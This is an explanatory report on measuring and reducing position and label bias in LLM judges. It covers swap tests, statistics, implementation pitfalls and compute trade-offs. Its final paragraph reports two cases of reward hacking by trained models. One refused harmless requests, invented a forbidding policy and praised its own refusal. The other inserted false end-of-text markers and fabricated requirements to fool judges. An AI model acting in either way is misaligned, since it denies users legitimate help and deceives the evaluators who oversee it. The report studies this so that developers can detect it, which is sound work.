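The tests should use the same prompt format that the judge will use in practice. The Llama-3.1-8B judge that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained with PA-GRPO was 2.5 to 4.9 points less consistent when it gave verdicts without written reasoning.

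### Both orders, and the direction of each flip

Judging every pair in both orders lets the developer measure consistency, order-averaged accuracy and consistent accuracy. The developer should also record which slot won each pair that flipped. If one slot won nearly all of them, the judge has a general bias, which a constant correction can reduce. A mixed pattern is harder to correct. On the news summaries described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the second slot on some pairs and the first on others, and Zhang, Meng and colleagues found 36 more order-dependent pairs that fitted neither pattern.

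The size of the bias can also depend on what the judge is assessing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 judges, found that they chose the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders on 4.2%. The bias towards the first slot was about three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness. A developer whose judge scores several qualities should test each one for order effects.

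A judge that uses the two letters equally often is not necessarily order-invariant. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tested UniBias, a method that switches off parts of the network that favour particular labels. Of seven versions of Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, the UniBias version had the smallest accuracy gap between prompts whose correct answer was "A" and those whose correct answer was "B". Yet it was consistent on only 23.0% of pairs, while a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would be consistent on about 50%. The UniBias version usually chose the same slot in both orders of a pair, but the slot varied from pair to pair.

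### The same answer in both slots

When both slots hold the same text, swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged. Order invariance then requires p(a,a) = 1 − p(a,a), so p(a,a) must be 0.5. In the constant-bias model, the content preference is zero, so the log-odds equal the bias b. The developer needs the probabilities or many sampled verdicts, because a deterministic judge that cannot declare a tie must pick one slot even if it has no bias. A judge that can declare a tie should do so.

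In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 4,000 answers with three judges. They also had each judge compare 500 candidates with another answer in both orders, on a five-step scale from +2 (a strong win for the first slot) to −2 (a strong win for the second). If the average verdict is q + b with the candidate first and −q + b with it second, half their sum is the bias b.

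| Judge | Ties on identical answers | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.8% | −0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | −0.33 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 42.3% | +0.89 |

DeepSeek and Qwen nearly passed the test that uses identical answers but favoured the second slot on real comparisons. When Gondara and colleagues compared every pair of candidates once, without balancing the order, DeepSeek selected the last-listed of four candidates in 44.6% of cases, against an expected 25%. Nemotron selected the first-listed in 67.5%.

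Failing a test with two identical texts is clear evidence of bias. A judge may pass because it detects that the texts are identical, so passing is weak evidence of invariance. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used a harder test, with two separate answers from the same model.

### Separating labels from order

*CalibraEval* (2024) uses the four prompts mentioned earlier, which combine both orders with both labellings. An unbiased judge picks the same candidate in all four. The table uses an invented judge to show why the ordinary swap is not enough. This judge favours the second slot by 1.2 in log-odds and the letter "A" by 1.0. Candidate a is better by 0.5.

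| Prompt | Log-odds for a | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: a, then B: b | 0.5 − 1.2 + 1.0 = 0.3 | a |
| A: b, then B: a | 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.7 | a |
| B: a, then A: b | 0.5 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −1.7 | b |
| B: b, then A: a | 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.7 | a |

The ordinary swap compares the first two prompts. The judge passes because its biases nearly cancel when "A" always comes first. Swapping only the labels in the first prompt gives the third, where the verdict changes and reveals the biases. Swapping only the order in the second prompt also gives the third, but swapping only the order in the first gives the fourth, where the verdict stays the same. A complete test therefore needs all four prompts.

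A developer can also replace the letters with arbitrary codes. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) did this with a Qwen model that chose images to match a prompt, and the preference for the first slot remained. A separate check with letters presented each set of four images in four orders, so that every image appeared once in every slot. The model chose the first slot in 52.5% of cases. Codes remove a preference for familiar letters, but the model could still prefer one code to another, so the developer should assign them at random.

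### What the PA-GRPO judge learned

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran the separate tests on their trained Llama-3.1-8B judge at temperature 0. The table gives consistency in per cent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary swap | Labels only | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0 | 92.2 | 85.1 |
| JudgeBench | 58.3 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| RewardBench | 82.7 | 87.5 | 82.0 |

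On JudgeBench, position had a much larger effect than labels. Swapping only the letter labels changed the judge's verdict on 21.0% of pairs, while swapping only the order changed it on 54.5%. The ordinary swap, which changes both, flipped fewer verdicts than swapping only the order. This would happen if the position and label biases opposed each other, as in the example above.

The problem is different on PreferenceBench, where the judge was consistent on 87.2% of pairs under the swap used in training, but on only 62.8% and 66.9% under the separate changes. "A" always appeared above "B" in training, whereas each separate change puts "B" first.

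The accuracies suggest that the judge did much worse on the changed prompts. Under the ordinary swap, it was right in both orders on 79.8% of PreferenceBench pairs and flipped on 12.8%, so its accuracy on the original prompts was between 79.8% and 92.6%. Its average accuracy over the original and relabelled prompts was 74.9%. If both tests used the same original prompts, its accuracy on the relabelled ones was only 57 to 70%. The same calculation gives 56 to 69% for the order-only change.

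A judge trained to be consistent may stay consistent only under the kinds of change it saw in training. A built-in guarantee such as Set-LLM's does not depend on the training examples, but it covers only order, not labels.

An unfamiliar layout does not always make a judge less consistent. On MT-Bench and RewardBench, the PA-GRPO judge was more consistent when only the letters changed than under the ordinary swap. The results include no untrained or ordinary GRPO judge for comparison, so they do not show how much PA-GRPO changed each bias. A developer could train on all four prompts instead of two, which would double the number of sampled outputs per pair.

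### Measuring random variation

A judge that samples its output can disagree with itself even when the prompt stays the same. Let p₁ be the probability that it picks a when a stands first, and p₂ the probability when a stands second. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂). Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average for the same order from the figure for opposite orders leaves

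excess disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

For the pair used earlier, with probabilities of 0.846 and 0.332, two judgments disagree 61.6% of the time when made in opposite orders and 35.2% of the time on average when made in the same order. Order therefore adds 26.4 points. The developer should repeat both orders, because one can be noisier than the other. In this example, repeated judgments disagree 26.1% of the time when *a* comes first and 44.4% when it comes second.

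Squaring the difference makes small shifts hard to detect from verdicts. If moving an answer changes its probability by 0.10, the excess is only one percentage point. A developer who uses the probability as a training reward should compare the probabilities directly.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most random variation in a judge's verdicts, but not always all of it. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier studies in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In the paper's own tests, each item was run three to five times with response caching turned off, because cached responses would make any judge look perfectly stable.

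Test-retest reliability does not measure order effects. In the same audit, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most repeatable judges, with reliability of at least 0.95, but they had the two largest position biases. Each judge's first-slot win rate was more than 10 points away from 50%.

### Consistency on harder pairs

Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on JudgeBench and the three easier chat benchmarks described earlier. Consistency fell as the tasks became harder and was very poor on JudgeBench. They interpret this as a sign that the judges were guessing.

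A steady bias can produce the same pattern. In the constant-bias model, a judge flips whenever its content preference is smaller than its bias. Suppose the bias is 1.2 in log-odds and content preferences are normally distributed around zero. With a standard deviation of 3, the judge flips on 31% of pairs. If the pairs are harder to tell apart and the standard deviation falls to 1, it flips on 77% with the same bias. The direction of the flips helps distinguish the explanations, because guessing should favour both slots about equally, while a constant bias always favours the same one.

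A test on easy pairs overstates how well a judge will do on difficult work, and it can also pick the wrong judge. *Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges by their chance-corrected agreement with the labels. The gap between the best and worst judges was 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

### New questions and newer models

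A trained judge also needs test pairs built on questions that are not in its training data. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to maths questions from the training set and on answers to questions the judges had never seen. Consistent accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 combinations of base model, training method and training data, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. A test that used only new answers to the training questions would have missed this loss. Mistral-24B, the largest of the three base models, usually lost the most.

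Their judges also did worse on answers from newer, stronger models, but further training on such answers removed much of the disadvantage. With DPO, judges trained from scratch on newer answers beat the old judges on those answers by 4.3 to 7.0 points. The lead fell to between 0 and 3.3 points when the old judges continued training on newer answers. Replacing an old judge carried little risk for older models' answers, on which judges trained only on newer answers scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the old judges.

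Consistent accuracy mixes order effects with ordinary mistakes, so a developer should report consistency separately. The test pairs should also represent those the judge will compare in real use. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained only on pairs for which the untrained Llama's verdict changed with the order. This is a sensible way to choose training examples, but filtering test pairs the same way would exaggerate order bias.

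### A judge that always picks the longer answer

A judge that counts words and picks the longer answer ignores order and labels, gives the same result on every run, and declares a tie when both answers are identical. Its consistency is 100% when the answers differ in length.

In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, so a judge that only counts words would agree with them about 60% of the time. Another judge might be right in both orders on 60% of pairs and flip on 20%. Its consistent accuracy is the same, but its order-averaged accuracy is 70%, and averaging the two orders might settle some of the flips correctly. Choosing by consistency alone would favour the word counter, because its choices don't depend on order.

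Real judges show a milder version of the problem. On ReasoningJudgeBench, GPT-4.1-mini was about as consistent as J4R, but it was wrong in both orders on about 24% of pairs, compared with 35% for J4R.

The developer can find a length bias by comparing the judge with people on the same pairs, grouped by difference in length. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, 4.7 percentage points more often than people did. For overall quality, this gap was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but +9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long.

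Other audits disagree about how common the bias is. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found it strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier models. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of its 21 judges, but that measure does not compare the judge's choices with human ones. Test design can also limit the problem. For each question in ReasoningJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues paired the correct and incorrect answers that were closest in length, so a judge can gain little by choosing on length alone.

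### How many pairs a test needs

The standard error of a consistency C measured on n independent pairs is √(C(1 − C)/n). On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, a consistency of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/350), or 2.1 points, and a 95% interval of about 76 to 84%. On ReasoningJudgeBench's 1,483 pairs, the same consistency has a standard error of 1.0 point.

On JudgeBench, Xu and colleagues report consistency of 81.1% (284 pairs) for EIS-GRPO and 77.7% (272 pairs) for its closest rival, ordinary GRPO with twice the training time. If the judges had seen separate sets of pairs, the difference of 3.4 points would have a standard error of 3.1 points and could easily be due to chance.

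Both judges saw the same pairs, however, so a paired test is more suitable. It uses only the pairs on which one judge was consistent and the other flipped. EIS-GRPO must have been the consistent judge on 12 more of these pairs than the other judge was, but we can't work out from the totals how many such pairs there were. The p-value below is the chance of a split at least this uneven if both judges were equally likely to be consistent.

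| Only EIS-GRPO consistent | Only GRPO consistent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 33 | 21 | 0.13 |
| 63 | 51 | 0.30 |

The last row is roughly what two judges would produce if their flips were unrelated. Judges trained from the same model probably flip on many of the same pairs, and that overlap would make the evidence stronger. Checking for overlap requires the verdicts on individual pairs, so a developer should save every verdict.

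Detecting a true difference of this size 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, requires about 2,200 pairs per judge if the judges are tested on different pairs. If they are tested on the same pairs, and one judge flips while the other doesn't on 15% of them, about 1,000 pairs are enough.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent. PreferenceBench has 2,000 pairs but only 200 prompts, so its effective sample may be much smaller than 2,000. Estimating the error by resampling whole prompts would account for this. The calculations also don't cover differences between training runs. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues averaged their training results over three runs with different random seeds.

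### Checking a claim of exact invariance

A method that guarantees order invariance should produce no flips, but a test on 350 pairs with no flips is still compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Comparing probabilities between the two orders is more sensitive, because a fault can shift the probability without changing the winner. The table lists common ways an implementation can break the guarantee.

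| Cause | How order gets back in | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tied importance scores | A program using PINE places tied answers in their input order | Break ties by the text of the answers |
| Floating-point rounding | Adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum | Repeat the test with 32-bit numbers |
| Batching | The software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes | Use the same batch size for both orders |
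| Sampling | Two runs draw different words from the same probabilities | Compare the probabilities, or use temperature 0 |
| Labels and instructions | A letter stays with its slot, or the prompt mentions "the first answer" | Remove such references, or test all four prompts |
| Tokenisation | A space or line break merges with different text after the swap | Convert each answer to tokens separately |
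| Length limits | The program cuts off the end of whichever answer comes last | Shorten each answer separately |
| Stored vectors | The software reuses keys and values from ordinary attention | Turn off prompt caching |

If the probabilities still differ clearly with 32-bit numbers, the developer can compare each token's vector in the two orders after every layer. In a correct implementation of PINE or Set-LLM, the vectors match at every layer, apart from rounding. The first layer where they differ is the place to look for the error.

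## Compute costs and the choice of method

Every remedy for order effects requires extra compute, either on each verdict or once in advance. Let C be the compute for one judgment in one order. Judging both orders takes 2C per pair, while a trained judge takes C per pair plus the compute to train it once.

### Total compute and waiting time

Zhu and colleagues object to judging twice because it doubles the time. It doubles the total compute, but not necessarily the waiting time, because the two runs are independent. A developer with spare capacity can send both prompts at once and wait only for the slower one. PINE's current code takes about as long as two ordinary calls, so it roughly doubles the waiting time as well as the compute.

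Caching can reduce the compute needed for the second order. The software stores the keys and values for the start of one prompt and reuses them for any prompt that starts with the same text. In J4R's prompt, the instructions and the question come before both answers, so the second order can reuse that part. The model must process the answers again, because their keys and values depend on the text before them. Suppose the shared part has 300 tokens, each answer has 400, and the explanation and verdict together have 270. If every token takes the same compute, one order takes 1,370 tokens and both orders with caching take 2,440, or 1.78C.

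Xu and colleagues estimate compute as 2MT operations, where M is the number of parameters and T the number of generated tokens. J4R has 7 billion parameters and generated 270 tokens per verdict on JudgeBench, so each verdict took about 3.8 trillion operations, not counting the prompt. By the same formula, judging both orders takes as much compute as one call to a judge twice the size that generates explanations of the same length.

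### When training pays for itself

J4R's training set has 10,000 pairs, and Xu and colleagues sampled 32 outputs for each, so one pass over the data takes 320,000 generations. Learning from a text takes roughly three times the compute of processing it once, so if generating an output takes C, the update takes about 3C. On that assumption, one pass takes about 1.28 million C. The trained judge saves C per pair compared with judging both orders, so the savings equal the training compute after about 1.3 million pairs.

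This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Break-even point (million verdicts) |
|---|---|
| One pass, 4C per training output, 2C for both orders | 1.3 |
| Caching lowers the cost of both orders to 1.78C | 1.6 |
| Each training output costs 6C | 1.9 |
| A verdict from the trained judge costs 1.5C | 3.2 |
| Three passes over the data | 3.8 |
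| The developer must also generate the training pairs | 5.5 |

The compute per output rises to 6C if the software also computes each output's probability under the reference model and under the model that produced it. The row with 1.5C reflects J4R's outputs becoming nearly 50% longer during training. It assumes the average training output was 25% longer than at the start, and it overstates the effect because the prompt does not grow. The number of passes is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives one pass for the supervised and DPO judges but no number for EIS-GRPO.

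Generating the pairs can take more compute than the reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from each of three models, two of which are about ten times the size of the judge. If each pair came from a different question and an answer takes as much compute per parameter as a verdict, the 10,000 pairs took about 4.2 million C to generate. A developer who already has labelled pairs can skip this step. Failed runs and staff time would raise the break-even point further.

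The comparison also treats one verdict from a trained judge as equal to two combined verdicts, although J4R still changes its verdict on 19% of JudgeBench pairs. Compared with a single judgment in random order, training never saves compute and is worthwhile only if it improves the verdicts. But a developer who already plans to train a judge with GRPO can switch to EIS-GRPO without extra training time and save compute from the first verdict.

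Supervised training takes much less compute because it generates no outputs. At 3C per example, adding swapped copies of JudgeLM's 3,500 examples adds 10,500C per pass, and the developer saves that much compute after 10,500 verdicts. That judge still changed its verdict on 21% of pairs.

### Written reasoning as a remedy

Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict needs no training, but it makes each call longer. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without reasoning, before and after PA-GRPO training. The table shows consistency as a percentage.

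| Benchmark | Untrained, verdict only | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained, verdict only | Trained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 | 68.2 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 34.8 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 | 61.3 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 | 76.2 | 80.1 | 82.7 |

Reasoning raised the untrained judge's consistency by 14 to 45 points but the trained judge's by less than 5. The trained judge was more consistent without reasoning than the untrained judge with it, and a verdict without reasoning takes only a few output tokens. For a developer who runs a judge in bulk, skipping reasoning could save more compute than judging only one order.

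In JudgeLM, reasoning before the scores raised consistency by less than one point. That judge had been trained on judging examples, so reasoning may help mainly when a model hasn't been trained to judge and its verdicts without reasoning depend on answer position. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

Models trained to reason at length are not always more consistent either. On ReasoningJudgeBench, DeepSeek-R1 was consistent on 72.9% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, on 74.5%. But R1's order-averaged accuracy, calculated from the identity given earlier, was 72.1%, about 10 points above V3's. Reasoning seems to have improved R1's judgment of content without making it less sensitive to order. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were consistent on 83.4% and 82.9% of pairs, only slightly more than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, at 81.7%.

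These models date from 2024 and 2025. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges but did not compare the same ones with and without reasoning.

The length of a judge's reasoning can affect compute far more than judging a pair in both orders does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge that scores one answer at a time. The versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning, and their agreement with a stronger judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively, on a scale where 100 is perfect. At 200 tokens per run, a pairwise judge could judge both orders with 400 tokens, less than half of what one 982-token run uses. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the two shorter runs or the one long run would be more accurate.

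### Swapping only doubtful verdicts

Most second calls confirm the first verdict, so a developer can save compute by swapping only the doubtful pairs. In the constant-bias model, the first run's log-odds z for the answer in the first slot equal the content preference for that answer plus the bias b. Averaging the log-odds over both orders leaves the content preference, z − b. If the bias may vary between pairs but never exceeds B in size, averaging can overturn the first verdict only when z lies between −B and B. The developer therefore needs to judge the other order only when z falls in that range.

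With B = 1.2, the second call is needed when the first run gives a probability between 0.23 and 0.77. For the pair used earlier, with s = 0.5 and b = 1.2, the judge gives the better answer a probability of 0.846 when it comes first. This is outside that range, so the developer accepts the verdict, which is correct. When the worse answer comes first, the judge gives it a probability of 0.668, so the developer makes the second call, and the average of the two runs favors the better answer.

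The saving depends on how hard the pairs are. Suppose the bias is always 1.2 and content preferences are normally distributed around zero. If their standard deviation is 3, the rule swaps 29% of pairs and uses 1.29C of compute on average; if it is 1, the rule swaps 49% and uses 1.49C. Swapped pairs also take twice as long, because the second call must wait for the first.

This rule gives the same winners as swap-and-average but does not find every pair whose verdict flips. Finding them all requires a limit of 2B, which raises the average compute in the easier example to 1.54C. The rule also makes the reported probability depend on order. In the example, the better answer gets 0.846 if it comes first and the two-order average of 0.589 if it comes second, so these probabilities would make a poor training reward.

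The developer has to estimate B from pairs judged in both orders and check it again when the material changes. The rule is poorly suited to a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, because it would accept almost all of that judge's near-certain verdicts.

### Both orders with a trained judge

A developer can also run a trained judge in both orders, but there is less position bias left to correct. Averaging over the two orders can raise accuracy by at most half the share of pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped. On JudgeBench, that limit is 9.4 points for J4R and 15.6 for the judge it was trained from.

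Xu and colleagues instead used extra compute to run the judge repeatedly and take a majority vote. Four runs raised J4R's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 56.9% to 62.0%, while thirty raised it only to 64.9%. CompassJudger-32B, a larger judge that uses about as much compute as four runs of J4R, reached 54.6%. Repeating the same order reduces random variation but not order bias. A developer who already samples several verdicts per pair should sample half of them in each order, which offsets a steady bias without generating more outputs.

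### Closed models and one-off evaluations

A developer who can reach a closed model only through an API can randomize the order of the answers, run both orders, or judge each answer in a separate prompt. A swap test on a few hundred pairs shows how often the order changes the verdict. If few verdicts change, one call per pair in random order is enough to estimate a win rate, though decisions about individual pairs may still justify a second call. Selective swapping is possible only if the API returns probabilities.

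Training a judge for a one-off evaluation is not worth the compute. Judging 5,000 pairs a second time takes 5,000C, while one pass of J4R's training takes 256 times as much. Zhu and colleagues report that their 7B judge handles 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so judging them in the other order would take about three more minutes. However, a developer who uses a judge that someone else has already trained needs compute only for the verdicts.

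### A judge that supplies a training reward

A judge that supplies the reward for another model must give far more verdicts. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and, in their pairwise experiment, rewarded each response by its share of wins against the others. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so judging every pair takes 28 calls in one order or 56 in both, while scoring each response separately takes 8. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with separate scoring, so Liu and colleagues ran no larger pairwise experiments.

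Their longest runs, which scored responses separately, had 1,200 steps and a batch size of 1,024. A pairwise run of that length would need about 4 million verdicts to judge each pair in one order if the batch size counts responses, or 34 million if it counts prompts. At that volume, training a more consistent judge could save more compute than it uses within one run, if the alternative is judging both orders.

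Order bias mainly adds noise to such a reward. Suppose a judge always picks the first slot, and the program lists the eight responses and shows the earlier one first in each pair. The first response then wins all seven of its comparisons and the last wins none. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages from +1.5 to −1.5, although they contain no information about quality. Judging both orders removes this noise by giving every response seven wins out of 14, but this judge then provides no signal. Because a response's place in the list is arbitrary, order errors should slow learning without pushing the model in a particular direction. Length bias is more dangerous because the model can learn to write longer responses, whereas it cannot choose their slots.

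The J4R and PA-GRPO papers evaluate their judges on benchmarks and do not use them to train another model. Liu and colleagues did train models, but they compared their pairwise judges by accuracy, not consistency. None of these experiments shows that a more order-robust judge produces a better model. A direct test would train the same model with each of two judges that differ only in consistency.

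Liu and colleagues' results are also a reason not to assume that it would. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard for both judges and trained models. The table shows chance-corrected agreement for judges that score one response at a time, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Trained models' scores from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell late in training |
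| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring rubrics | 89.7 | fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning first learned from the standard | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning first learned from the standard | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

The judge with the lowest agreement produced models with high scores, while the one with the highest agreement did not. A judge's agreement or consistency score on a benchmark is therefore a weak predictor of its value as a reward.

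Even the high scores were misleading. One model trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them and praise its own refusal. The model trained with the pairwise reasoning judge added false end-of-text markers and new requirements that its own response met. These tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Judging both orders offers little protection, because the response contains the misleading text in either position. Before using a judge as a reward at scale, a developer should train a small model with it and have people read the responses.
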